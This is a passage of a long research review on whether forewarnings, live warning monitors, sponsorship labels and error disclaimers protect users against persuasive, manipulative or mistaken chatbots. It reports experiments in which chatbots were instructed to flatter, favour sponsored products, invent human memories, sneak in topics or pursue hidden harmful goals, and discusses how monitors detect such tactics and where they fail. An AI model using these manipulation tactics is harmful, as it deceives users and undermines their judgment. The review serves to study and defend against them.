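The second experiment tested the warning. Weeks in advance, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They then gave some participants a biased AI assistant. One group learned of the bias before writing and another immediately afterwards. Opinions in both groups moved towards the AI's side as much as they did without a warning, and Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

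The researchers had expected the warning to work, partly because similar messages had worked against misinformation, so wishful analysis is unlikely to explain the null result. But the experiment had only 1,097 people spread over at least four groups, so it is good evidence against a large benefit and weaker evidence against one the size of DiGiuseppe and Robison's.

### Why did some warnings work?

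The warnings differed in content as well as in results.

| Warning | What it told people | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand, general | Models can have motives and present one side | Reduced by 1.8 and 3.2 points out of 100 |
| Orchinik and Rand, specific | The same, plus the direction of the persuasion | Reduced by 3.5 points out of 100 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot's instructions, including its position and method | Reduced |
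| DiGiuseppe and Robison, undirected | AI may be biased despite efforts to prevent it | Reduced less than by the party warnings, if at all |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison, light | The training data favours the other party | Reduced by 23 per cent |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison, heavy | The same, plus the chief executive's politics | Reduced by 28 per cent |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, before writing | The suggestions will be biased | No reduction |

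The most obvious difference is that all the successful warnings came before a conversation, where the chatbot argues in its own messages and the user can object in reply. The heavy warning made people argue back. An autocomplete suggestion appears in the middle of the user's own sentence, when there is nobody to argue with and the user is thinking about what to write next.

Dolan reports that Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the autocomplete research, lists several ways writing could change an opinion. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have just written, or infer their opinion from it. Or the suggestions may simply bring one side's arguments to mind, so that people think of those arguments when they give their view in the survey.

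A warning could easily fail to counter any of these. A man who has written three paragraphs in favour of standardized tests has his own essay as evidence of what he thinks, and he still has it after hearing that the software was biased. The people who accepted no suggestions fit the last explanation best, since they had used none of the AI's wording and so had no need to stay consistent with it, but they may still have adopted its ideas. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with AI, found that suggestions drew writers' attention while they were forming ideas, and that writers then developed the suggested framing themselves. It did not test causes, but it describes a process that would lead people to express the AI's point in their own words.

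A related explanation is that people did not notice the bias. Most people who used the biased assistant thought its suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. Someone who accepts that the tool is biased but sees nothing wrong with a particular suggestion has no reason to resist it.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) shows that this can also happen in a chat. When language models had instructions to promote sponsored products, 61.2 per cent of shoppers chose one, compared with 22.4 per cent of those who used ordinary search results. With an explicit warning and labels, only 35.1 per cent correctly identified the promoted products. Political debate may be a favourable case for warnings because the persuasion is easy to recognize, as when a chatbot keeps telling users that they are wrong about immigration.

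Wording probably matters as well. The two weakest warnings in the table said that the AI was or might be biased. The stronger ones gave people a reason to think it was working against them, either because someone had told it to persuade them or because it leaned towards the other party. The persuasion knowledge model would predict this, since people can mistake bias for a technical defect, whereas knowing about a motive helps them interpret what they read next.

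DiGiuseppe and Robison provide the clearest evidence on this question, because all their participants had the same kind of conversation and only the screen beforehand varied. However, their party warnings changed several things at once, including how hostile the source seemed and how much detail people read. Nobody has tested a warning about motives for autocomplete, so we don't know whether better wording would have made the warning effective there.

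Differences in topic explain less. Orchinik and Rand's second experiment and the autocomplete study both included the death penalty, and their warnings worked about equally well across topics, though the groups were too small to be certain. People's existing beliefs may matter more than the topic. Orchinik and Rand's AI argued against each person's own view, and DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited people who held the belief under attack. Both groups had a view to defend, which is when forewarning has traditionally worked best. The autocomplete study's writing assistant took a fixed side on each topic, so some of its users presumably already agreed with it or had no firm opinion.

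The difference between arguing and writing seems the most convincing of these explanations, followed by the difference in wording. An experiment could test this by giving people the same warning, that others are using the AI to persuade them, before a chat and before writing an essay on the death penalty. If the warning worked only in the chat, the earlier warning didn't fail because of its wording.

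### Forewarnings without a refutation

All seven warnings in the table are forewarnings rather than inoculations, because none gives and refutes a weakened example of what the AI will say. The message that Williams-Ceci and colleagues gave people after they had written came too late to be an inoculation.

These experiments therefore aren't evidence for or against McGuire's method. They leave open whether inoculation would work against autocomplete, where the warnings failed, and whether it would work better in conversation than a few sentences of warning. The conversation results do show that a motive to resist can be enough to reduce persuasion when people are defending their own opinion.

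*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a more demanding kind of preparation, in which people play the part of a language model going through its training. Participants who had done this were less likely to go along with a persuasive AI across three scenarios, including a hotel recommendation. Yet they rated the hotel chatbot as more persuasive than untrained participants did (5.23 against 4.44). Perhaps they had become better at noticing persuasion. If so, people's ratings of a chatbot's persuasiveness are a poor measure of whether it persuaded them. The exercise is active and comes before exposure, but it teaches how models come to behave as they do rather than refuting a sample of their persuasion.

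A real inoculation against a political chatbot might show a short, weak exchange in which an AI lists four facts in favour of a new bypass and leaves out the cost. It would then explain that a selection of true facts can still mislead, and suggest asking for the best case on the other side. For a writing assistant, it could show half a sentence about school tests, the ending a biased tool would offer, and two other equally natural endings.

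A user who had read either message would still face a large number of claims. In the debating experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers held it to human speed and length. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Testing whether inoculation helps would require comparing it with both a plain warning and no message, which no published experiment on AI persuasion described here has done.

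### The cost to accurate answers

DiGiuseppe and Robison's heavy warning made people harder to persuade, but the result looks like a failure if the aim is to leave them with accurate beliefs. The chatbot had instructions to be truthful, and the warning meant that fewer people gave up a belief that most economists think is wrong. The case isn't quite as clear as correcting a date, because one of the six statements, that the government should balance its budget as a household does, is partly about what people want from government. But most of the six concern how the economy works.

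Orchinik and Rand's experiments can't show whether their warning has the same drawback, because their topics have decent arguments on both sides and so no correct answer for people to move towards or away from. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge this, and say that future work should look at persuasion that benefits people and aim for discernment rather than general scepticism. The stable level of trust in AI is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't measure discernment. People can trust AI as much as before and still discount a good argument because they have just read that the AI may have motives.

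A warning gives users a reason to be suspicious but doesn't help them tell which claims are false, so they may not reject mainly the false ones. In the debating experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with how much of what it said was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

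If a warning weakens all persuasion equally, it makes people less likely to believe accurate claims as well as false ones, as general suspicion of headlines does. Its value then depends on how much of what people hear is accurate. The same warning could help users of a campaign's misleading chatbot but harm users of a general assistant that is mostly right.

This also makes warnings useful to people who don't want false beliefs corrected. DiGiuseppe and Robison modelled their messages on attacks that politicians already make on AI companies, and the messages worked without false statements. A politician whose favourite economic claim is wrong could do the same by accurately pointing out which party the chatbot's owner has donated to. The heavy warning also made people less willing to have an AI challenge their views again, so it could keep them from starting conversations that would have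 corrected them.

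## Is it better to warn users during the conversation?

A warning given before a conversation has to describe an answer the model hasn't given yet, and the user has to remember it while thinking about something else. Orchinik and Rand, like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, tested warnings only before the conversation. At the end of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's survey, about a fifth of the people who had seen the chatbot's instructions did not remember seeing them. A just-in-time warning, given during the conversation, relies less on memory, but something has to detect the manipulation first.

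### A briefing or a barking dog

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared the two approaches in the *AI Watchdog* experiment, published in August 2026. The 150 participants, all in the United States, had two conversations with a chatbot. They planned the week in Paris, then researched the pros and cons of social media for a presentation at work. Each conversation contained five steered turns, one for each type of manipulation:

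- Sycophancy: the chatbot complimented the user's taste or instincts, then made a suggestion.
- Brand bias: it favoured one of two named options, as with the Paris hotels.
- Anthropomorphization: it claimed a human memory or sensation, such as still remembering the smell of the bread.
- Sneaking: it introduced a topic the user hadn't raised as if it followed from their question.
- Harmful generation: it encouraged something unwise, such as overeating on holiday or showing clients' names in the presentation.

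The chatbot chose its own words, so the manipulation might not have appeared. Two of the researchers checked 150 turns without knowing which ones the script had steered. Each found manipulation in 45 of the 51 steered turns and in two of the 99 others.

The experiment had five groups of 30, including a control group with no protection. Two groups read a briefing that defined the five types, and one of these also drafted a manipulative message. The drafting exercise made that group's briefing active in the same loose sense as games such as *Bad News*.

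The other two groups had an animated dog beside the chat. When a separate language model classified an answer as manipulative, the dog barked and a message appeared with the suspected type of manipulation and a prompt to reconsider the exchange. One group could dismiss the message, while the other had to write a reply before continuing, though any reply was accepted.

| Protection | Average compliance rate | Adjusted *p*, compared with no protection |
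|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | |
| Briefing | 60.0% | .073 |
| Briefing and drafting exercise | 59.3% | .073 |
| Live warning, dismissable | 53.7% | .004 |
| Live warning, written reply required | 63.0% | .147 |

Only the dismissable live warning significantly reduced compliance. Half the control group (about 15 people) chose the more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13 per cent of those who got this warning (about four people).

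The researchers had predicted that the live warning with a required reply would work best. They suggest that writing a reply may use up attention people need to examine the chatbot's message, but they didn't measure attention. The two live-warning groups also did not differ significantly (adjusted *p* = .194), so there is only weak evidence that the required reply made the warning worse.

### What groups of 30 can't settle

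The experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from the briefings, so the table doesn't show that only live warnings work. Compliance was about 12 points lower with the briefings, which would be a useful benefit if it were real. But compliance varied a lot within each group, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. With 30 people per group, the true difference between two groups has to be about 15 points for an experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

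Five groups allow ten comparisons, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance. Poonsiriwong and colleagues raised their *p*-values to allow for this. Based on their figures, each briefing's *p*-value would have been about .02 before this adjustment, below the usual threshold of .05. Combining the two briefing groups gives a reduction of roughly 12 points, with a margin of error of about eight. Nobody planned that comparison, so it isn't proof, but the result is more consistent with a modest benefit than with no benefit.

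The evidence that a live warning works better than a briefing is even weaker. The difference between the dismissable warning and the plain briefing was 6.3 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so the live warning could be much better or slightly worse.

A larger experiment would also need a better baseline. At eight of the ten steered turns, participants either accepted or declined a suggestion, and people accept many suggestions from a helpful assistant anyway. No group received the same suggestions without the flattery or the invented memories, so we don't know how much of the 71.7 per cent came from manipulation. The dog may also have made people more reluctant to accept any suggestion. Participants made choices at neutral turns too, which could help to answer this, but the compliance rate doesn't include them.

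### Noticing and resisting

The main planned outcome was whether people noticed the manipulation. They could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80 per cent never flagged a steered turn. On average, people flagged about 10 per cent of steered turns in each briefing group, 3.7 per cent in the control group, 4.3 per cent with the dismissable warning and 0.7 per cent with the required reply. These differences just missed statistical significance (*p* = .059).

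The people who resisted most therefore flagged little more than people with no protection. When asked afterwards how much manipulation there had been, they also gave the lowest average rating of any group, 3.12 out of 7, though ratings did not differ significantly between groups. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that recognizing manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes. Flagging is a poor test of this idea in the live-warning groups, because people have little reason to flag a message when a dog has just barked at it. The low ratings are harder to explain this way.

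Participants flagged only 4.0 per cent of the flattering turns but followed 77.0 per cent of the suggestions that came with them. They flagged claims to human experience most often (14.0 per cent) but still followed 73.3 per cent of those suggestions. They followed far fewer of the suggestions that showed brand bias (29.3 per cent), possibly because they could compare two named options. Following a suggestion isn't necessarily a failure to resist, though, because someone can know that a chatbot has never smelled bread and still like the sound of the bakery it recommends.

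People who trusted AI more were more likely to comply (a correlation of 0.22) and reported less awareness of manipulation (−0.33). People who scored better on a test of spotting misinformation flagged more steered turns (0.19) but complied about as often as others (−0.07). These correlations are fairly weak. The researchers measured trust after the conversations, so people may have trusted AI more because they had liked its suggestions.

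Some people don't challenge flattery because they defer to the AI. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a participant who knew very little about AI responded to an excessively flattering chatbot by saying they would "immediately assume that the AI is right". For users like this, a warning has to overcome their trust in the AI as well as their enjoyment of the compliment.

A much larger experiment tested warnings about flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw a banner above the chat throughout. One banner said only that the chatbot was AI. Another added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third also mentioned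 harm to relationships and well-being.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. Both banners about flattery made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But neither significantly reduced people's belief that they were in the right or increased their willingness to apologize or make amends.

The paper's title overstates the contrast between perception and influence. The flattery banners lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, which are nearly the same size, although only the effect on objectivity was significant. The data are also compatible with a reduction of up to 0.20 in people's belief that they were right, which is larger than the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues had chosen as the smallest effect worth detecting. The evidence that the banners failed is stronger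 for willingness to make amends, where the estimates were close to zero.

Both flattery banners also left people feeling just as understood and cared for. If flattery works through those feelings, knowing that the chatbot flatters everyone may not help much. Each banner stayed the same throughout the conversation and never referred to a particular reply, so it was closer to a standing disclaimer than a just-in-time warning.

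### Reading the manipulator's plan

Live warnings had a much larger effect in an experiment with DISARM, an interface that Smith and colleagues described in October 2026. They asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful goal, such as pushing high-risk decisions on someone who asked about managing money. Participants chose from topics on which they had earlier expressed little belief in the chatbot's position and little confidence in their own answer. They then sent seven to ten messages.

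After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure it used, and the earlier replies were tagged too. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and explained how the tactic might work and what goal it might serve. Participants could also open a summary of the manipulation so far.

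DISARM reduced people's average shift towards the belief the chatbot was promoting from 15.30 points out of 100 to 3.30, a reduction of 78 per cent. Given the margin of error, the disclosures could have removed anywhere from about half of the shift to all of it.

As in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, some of the movement in both groups may be due to drift towards milder answers, and some of the apparent resistance may be due to embarrassment.

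This is a far bigger reduction than the 23 and 28 per cent that DiGiuseppe and Robison found for warnings before a conversation, but the timing may not be the reason. DISARM showed people the chatbot's goal and which of its phrases served it, which is much more information than the pre-conversation warnings gave. Smith and colleagues had no group that was briefed in advance, so we don't know how well the same information would have worked before the first message. They also tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary as a package, so any one of these might account for most of the reduction.

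DISARM also didn't have to detect the manipulation, because the chatbot produced a plan before each reply that named any tactic and hidden goal it would use, and the interface showed users what was in that plan. An outside monitor wouldn't normally have access to such a plan.

The researchers tried using a language model to identify the tactics from the conversation alone, but it was unreliable. They measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two researchers who labelled 100 replies agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49), and the model's agreement with them was barely better than chance (0.01 to 0.11). The 78 per cent is therefore evidence of what warnings can do when the monitor is given the tactics in advance.

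Even with this help, people in the DISARM group showed no resistance in 40.5 per cent of the 1,927 messages that Smith and colleagues classified. People disputed the content of the advice in 28.4 per cent but challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6 per cent. Those who went along with the chatbot more often also moved further towards its goal (a correlation of 0.28), perhaps because people who are harder to persuade argue more.

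The disclosures lowered trust in the chatbot's good intentions from 5.02 to 3.51 out of 7. That was appropriate, since its intentions were bad. The experiment had no honest chatbot for comparison, so it can't show whether the same interface would also lower people's trust in good advice.

### "Sponsored" labels

Paid recommendations can be labeled without guessing the motive from the text, because the seller knows which products it is promoting. Such labels are becoming a practical matter as chatbot advertising grows. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026) reports that more than 100,000 advertisers have used ChatGPT and that its ads are available in 89 countries. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the system that selects these ads is separate from the one that writes replies. Researchers have mostly studied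 a harder case, in which the chatbot itself promotes the product in its answer.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* is the largest of these studies. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a selection in which the researchers had randomly picked a fifth as "sponsored". When a chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8 per cent of people chose one. When it tried to persuade people to choose them, 61.2 per cent did. Another group faced the same persuasion but received a warning beforehand and saw "Sponsored" labels on the promoted books. In this group, 55.5 per cent chose a sponsored book, a reduction of 5.7 points that was not statistically significant (adjusted *p* = .47).

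This result rules out the possibility that the label removes most of the persuasion, but the label could still reduce it. The margin of error is about seven points, so the true reduction could be as large as 12 points, or about a third of the increase that persuasion had produced. The researchers designed the experiment to detect differences of about ten points. They also tested the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one finished, so other differences between the groups may have affected the comparison.

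The labels may have drawn attention to the wrong thing. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats about the other books or described them flatly, and a label on the sponsored book doesn't show that the chatbot has undersold the others. Sometimes the chatbot also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Choosing a labelled book isn't necessarily a mistake, though, since the researchers picked the sponsored books at random and a reader might have liked the sound of one.

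People can also notice steering and still follow it. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had a GPT-4 shopping assistant favour one of two products in an imaginary purchase. About 61 per cent of participants noticed. The assistant still influenced their choices significantly, although it had a stronger effect on those who hadn't noticed.

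Labels may instead work indirectly, by reducing trust in the assistant. NIM's *How Sponsored Content Affects Consumer Decisions in AI-Powered Retail* describes an experiment by a German market research institute, in which 555 people imagined buying a tablet with help from a digital sales assistant. Labels had no direct effect on whether people followed the assistant's recommendation, but they made it seem less honest, and people who considered it less honest followed its recommendation less often. Labels did not reduce trust when the assistant was a talking avatar.

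The most encouraging evidence comes from *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an experiment with 179 people. Its chatbot worked advertisements into its replies and, for some users, added a small "Sponsored" link in the corner. The label reduced people's trust and made them less inclined to follow the chatbot's suggestions. Yet about half of the people shown the label said they hadn't noticed it, and only a few clicked on it. The six groups had about 30 people each, and the researchers measured what people reported rather than what they bought.

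### False alarms, habituation and control of the monitor

Outside an experiment, a monitor would process mostly ordinary conversation. In the *AI Watchdog* group with dismissable warnings, the classifier missed about 1.3 of the ten steered turns per person and raised an alarm on about 4.1 of the other 18. Nearly a third of its alarms therefore came on turns where the script contained no manipulation. The human check found manipulation in only 2 per cent of such turns, so most of these alarms were probably false.

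A much larger share of warnings would be wrong if manipulation were rare. If one answer in 100 were manipulative, a monitor with the same error rates would catch about nine of the ten manipulative answers in every 1,000 and wrongly flag more than 220 of the others. About 96 per cent of its warnings would be wrong, and users would have good reason to ignore it. Mistaken warnings can also do direct harm. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research on a wearable fact-checker whose errors steered people away from accurate information.

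Even accurate warnings lose their effect as people get used to them, a process called habituation. Security research that Poonsiriwong and colleagues review suggests that changing a warning's appearance can slow this decline. The dog barked about 13 times per person and always looked the same. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe a brain-imaging study in which people disregarded warnings more when they interrupted another task than when they arrived at a quieter moment. This is a problem for just-in-time warnings, which are supposed to interrupt at the moment of decision.

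Smith and colleagues tried to limit the problem by making only their first notice compulsory. Interviewees had found a permanent panel of details overwhelming and rarely used it, so the final interface replaced it with a summary they could open when they wanted. This seems a sensible compromise, but both experiments lasted a single session, so they did not test whether people would still pay attention after a month.

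Someone has to run the monitor, which needs to read everything the user writes. In a survey that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, 82 per cent of people considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. The *AI Watchdog* classifier used an openly available model that might eventually run on the user's own device, but in the experiment it ran on the researchers' system. A company that collected the same data could learn which users are easiest to steer. It could also use the warnings to steer them, since the dismissable warning changed people's choices without making them report more manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore want independent audits of both the monitor and the chatbot.

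The company that provides the chatbot can see the chatbot's instructions and perhaps its plans, so it could often warn users more accurately than an outsider could. But the company may also profit from the manipulation, and if it knows an answer is slanted, it can correct the answer instead of warning about it. Smith and colleagues suggest using a model's plan to stop a manipulative reply before the user sees it, but there may be no plan to read if the slant is an accidental result of training. An independent monitor has less reason to hide the problem, but it has to work from the text, a method that failed in Smith and colleagues' pilot.

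## Do advance warnings help users catch AI answers that are simply wrong?

Suppose the chatbot in the Paris example says that the Louvre is open on Tuesdays, when the museum is closed. This mistake looks just like a correct answer and uses none of the manipulation techniques taught in *Bad News*, so knowing them would not help a user spot it.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people respond to wrong AI answers. They note that correct and invented answers can be equally fluent and confident. They also distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. People may doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the mistake. Warnings mostly aim to create doubt, but a user who doubts an answer about the Louvre benefits only if they then check the museum's website.

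The wording of a wrong answer gives few signs of the error. The closest equivalent to a warning about manipulation techniques would therefore be an advance message telling users to check the kinds of content that models often get wrong, such as numbers, policy details or citations. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared riskier with safer kinds of content, so we don't know whether such a message would make people check more selectively.

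### How often are the answers wrong?

AI error rates depend on the question and on what counts as an error. In 2025, a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found a significant issue in 45 per cent of AI assistants' answers to news questions. That figure includes sourcing problems, so it isn't the share of answers that were false. More capable models have since replaced those tested.

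Accuracy on medical questions can vary widely even for the same models. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 members of the public and ten clinical scenarios. Working alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases but chose the right course of action in only 56.3 per cent. People who used the same models identified relevant conditions in under 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in under 44.2 per cent, no better than people using their ordinary resources.

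Many of the failures therefore came from the communication between the user and the model, and a warning that AI makes mistakes does not help someone who forgets to mention a symptom.

A public database listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by mid-May 2026. We can't calculate a rate because we don't know how many filings used AI. But lawyers have a professional duty to check their citations, and Blanchard and colleagues reasonably conclude that awareness may not be enough when checking is burdensome and easy to skip.

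### Telling people that AI makes mistakes

The best-known experiment on warnings about AI error is now dated because it used GPT-3.5. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, had the model answer 54 general questions correctly, then produce versions with minor and major fabrications. In one example, "white" became a pale violet hue in the minor version and neon green in the major one. Each of the 419 participants rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind. About half the participants saw a tag on every answer saying that responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

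| Answer | Average accuracy rating out of 5, no warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Major fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning reduced belief in false answers without reducing belief in correct ones. The share of major fabrications that people rated as inaccurate rose from 48 to 57 per cent. The share for minor ones rose from 25 to 32 per cent, so people missed about two-thirds of them even with a warning beside the answer. People were just as willing to like or share false answers with the warning as without it.

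Twelve of the 18 answers were false, a much higher share than in ordinary use. The researchers had asked the model to make up these false answers, and many participants said they looked for logical errors or a lack of common sense. Looking for those signs might help users spot an absurd fabrication involving neon green, but it wouldn't help them spot a plausible error such as the wrong closing day.

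Later experiments have been less encouraging about general warnings. Blanchard and colleagues report that in a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used the model's diagnostic advice. Bo and colleagues gave 400 people AI help with logic problems and numerical estimates. A permanent disclaimer reduced reliance on wrong answers in some versions of the experiment, but it generally didn't help people both follow the AI's right answers and ignore its wrong ones. Some groups became more confident after misjudging when to rely on the AI.

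Perhaps the usual disclaimer is too short. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the disclaimer with a set of cards in an experiment on health information with 500 Americans. Each card named a risk, showed an example conversation and explained what was wrong with the AI's reply. In one example, a user mentions a partner, and the AI assumes the partner is a husband. The cards come before exposure and refute an example, so they pass the three-question test for an inoculation, although many of the risks they cover aren't factual errors.

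Trust in AI for health information was 2.73 out of 5 among people who saw the cards, compared with 3.13 among those who saw only the disclaimer. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. But people who saw the cards were no more confident about when to rely on AI (3.85 versus 3.97). In exploratory analyses, the cards lowered trust most among people who knew least about AI, and raised confidence only among those who knew more.

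Zhou and colleagues showed all the participants the same five unedited AI answers and asked about their attitudes afterwards. They didn't measure whether anyone caught a mistake. Lower trust may be sensible for people who trusted AI too much, but it doesn't help them identify which answer to check.

A more practical warning might include advice on what to do. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a survey whose respondents mostly knew already that AI makes mistakes. They disliked vague reminders and preferred concrete advice such as "double-check for accuracy". People may not follow such advice even if they like it.

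### Less trust, much the same influence

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a test of inoculation against AI-written falsehoods. In two experiments with 1,223 Americans in total, most participants read a misleading article, written with ChatGPT, that argued for trickle-down economics. Some first read a passage explaining why AI can be biased or wrong. The researchers call this a source-focused inoculation, but it is closer to a detailed forewarning because it discredits the source without refuting a sample of the argument.

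In the first experiment, the passage lowered trust in AI-generated information but did not reduce the article's influence on people's reasoning about economics. ChatGPT's own disclaimer, shown after the article, affected neither.

For the second experiment, the researchers wrote a longer, more relevant passage warning that AI tools can invent statistics, quotes and experts. The new article cited a non-existent professor who had supposedly found a 30 per cent increase in innovation. The passage again lowered trust. This time it may also have slightly reduced the article's influence, by 0.25 standard deviations, but the result was not significant. A correction after the article reduced its influence significantly compared with no intervention (0.36), but not significantly more than the advance passage did. People who got both the passage and the correction ended up close to those who had never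 read the misleading claims.

The invented professor shows why errors are hard to catch even with an advance warning. Readers knew that AI makes up experts, but they couldn't tell from the article whether this one existed. They learned from the correction that this article's evidence was largely wrong, which they couldn't have learned from the advance passage. Nobody read an accurate AI-written article after the passage, so we don't know whether the passage would also have made people doubt accurate information.

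Even a warning that identifies the false item may not be enough. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with deepfakes, AI-made videos of people saying things they never said. In the first two, a fictional local official seemed to admit taking a bribe. Before watching, some participants read a generic warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that this video was one. The table shows the share of participants in the second experiment who thought the official was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

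| Warning | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| Generic | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Specific | 47.1% | 65.8% |

In a control group that couldn't hear the confession, the figure was 10.4 per cent. The specific warning removed roughly three-fifths of the deepfake's effect on the researchers' seven-point scale of guilt, but nearly half of the people who read the warning still relied on the video.

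Some of them presumably didn't believe the warning. But among the 52 people in the first experiment who saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake, 54 per cent still used it to conclude that the official was guilty. In the third experiment, about a vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat, the figure was 50 per cent of 30 people.

The generic warning didn't make people more likely to think that either video was fake, but it lowered their ratings of guilt for both, including the real one. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against generic warnings about deepfakes.

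The confession may have kept influencing participants partly because the official was fictional. They knew nothing else about the case, so some may have treated the confession as part of a story. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. However, according to PsyPost's *deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, altered videos of the real politicians Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma also lowered viewers' opinions of them, even though viewers found the videos hard to believe.

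*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports the same partial protection in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in the United Kingdom. In the deepfake, a witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. Telling participants that the witness had fraud convictions made the accusation less convincing but did not make the deepfake warning work better. The researchers suggest that people kept using the accusation because nothing else explained who was driving. If so, a warning about a chatbot's wrong answer should work better when the user can get the right one.

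### Putting the doubt in the right place

A fixed warning applies equally to every answer, whereas an "I'm not sure" within an answer can show users which answers to doubt. This works well if the phrase appears in the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how much the benefit of warnings depends on placing them accurately. The researchers knew which turns in a collaborative task were wrong, and when they added expressions of uncertainty to exactly those turns, acceptance of them fell from 59 to 34 per cent. Acceptance of correct turns went from 79 to 74 per cent, which was not a significant change. When the researchers used the system's own estimate of its uncertainty, it missed some errors, and acceptance of the missed errors rose from 56 to 62 per cent.

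That rise is small but makes sense. If some answers come with a statement of uncertainty, people may assume that answers without one are reliable. Misinformation researchers have found a similar effect with fact-checking labels, where people can assume that unlabeled posts are accurate.

Models have also tended to sound surer than they should. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research showing that they use little cautious language. It also cites a 2023 study in which their stated confidence averaged 94 per cent regardless of how good their explanations were. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues review, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the confidence of the model's language matched its accuracy.

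Asking the model to explain its answer is a less reliable way to catch errors. Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while links to sources reduced their reliance on incorrect ones. An explanation may make an answer feel complete without helping people check it the way a source does. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several styles of explanation. The odds of people accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with the style they rated most helpful as with the style they rated second.

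The most promising result for an advance message comes from Cabrera and colleagues, also in the review. They gave people descriptions of where a particular AI system tended to fail, and people got better at detecting errors in three kinds of task. For the trip to Paris, the message might be that the assistant is good at suggesting neighbourhoods but often gets opening days wrong. Somebody would first have to measure where the assistant fails, and do so again whenever the model changed.

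### Learning from AI's failures

A different approach is to let people experience the errors. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Aleksey Komissarov, February 2026) proposes that AI users typically move from enthusiasm to disillusionment and then to well-judged trust. A course can guide them through these stages by having them work with AI on tasks where it fails. They then learn when to accept an answer, verify it or ask a human expert.

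The evidence so far comes from one online course with 57 students, from which Komissarov describes two cases. One student let an AI design a whole program, which then gave wrong results during a live demonstration without showing an error message. Afterwards the student took over designing the structure and tested the AI's code. In the other case, an AI lavishly praised a student's statistical method, but a classmate immediately spotted a flaw in it. The student who had received the praise then began asking the AI what was wrong with an approach before asking whether it was good.

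These sensible habits involve checking rather than general suspicion. But the course had no control group and no validated measure of trust, and Komissarov says the idea is untested. McGuire's work also supports it less than Komissarov suggests. Komissarov compares telling students about hallucinations to McGuire's unsuccessful supportive defence, but that defence gave reasons for a belief, while a lecture on hallucinations gives reasons for doubt. McGuire's successful refutations were also texts that students simply read, so his results don't show that people have to be fooled to learn.

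A fair test would randomly assign people to the course or to a lecture on the same errors, then give both groups a mix of right and wrong answers some weeks later.

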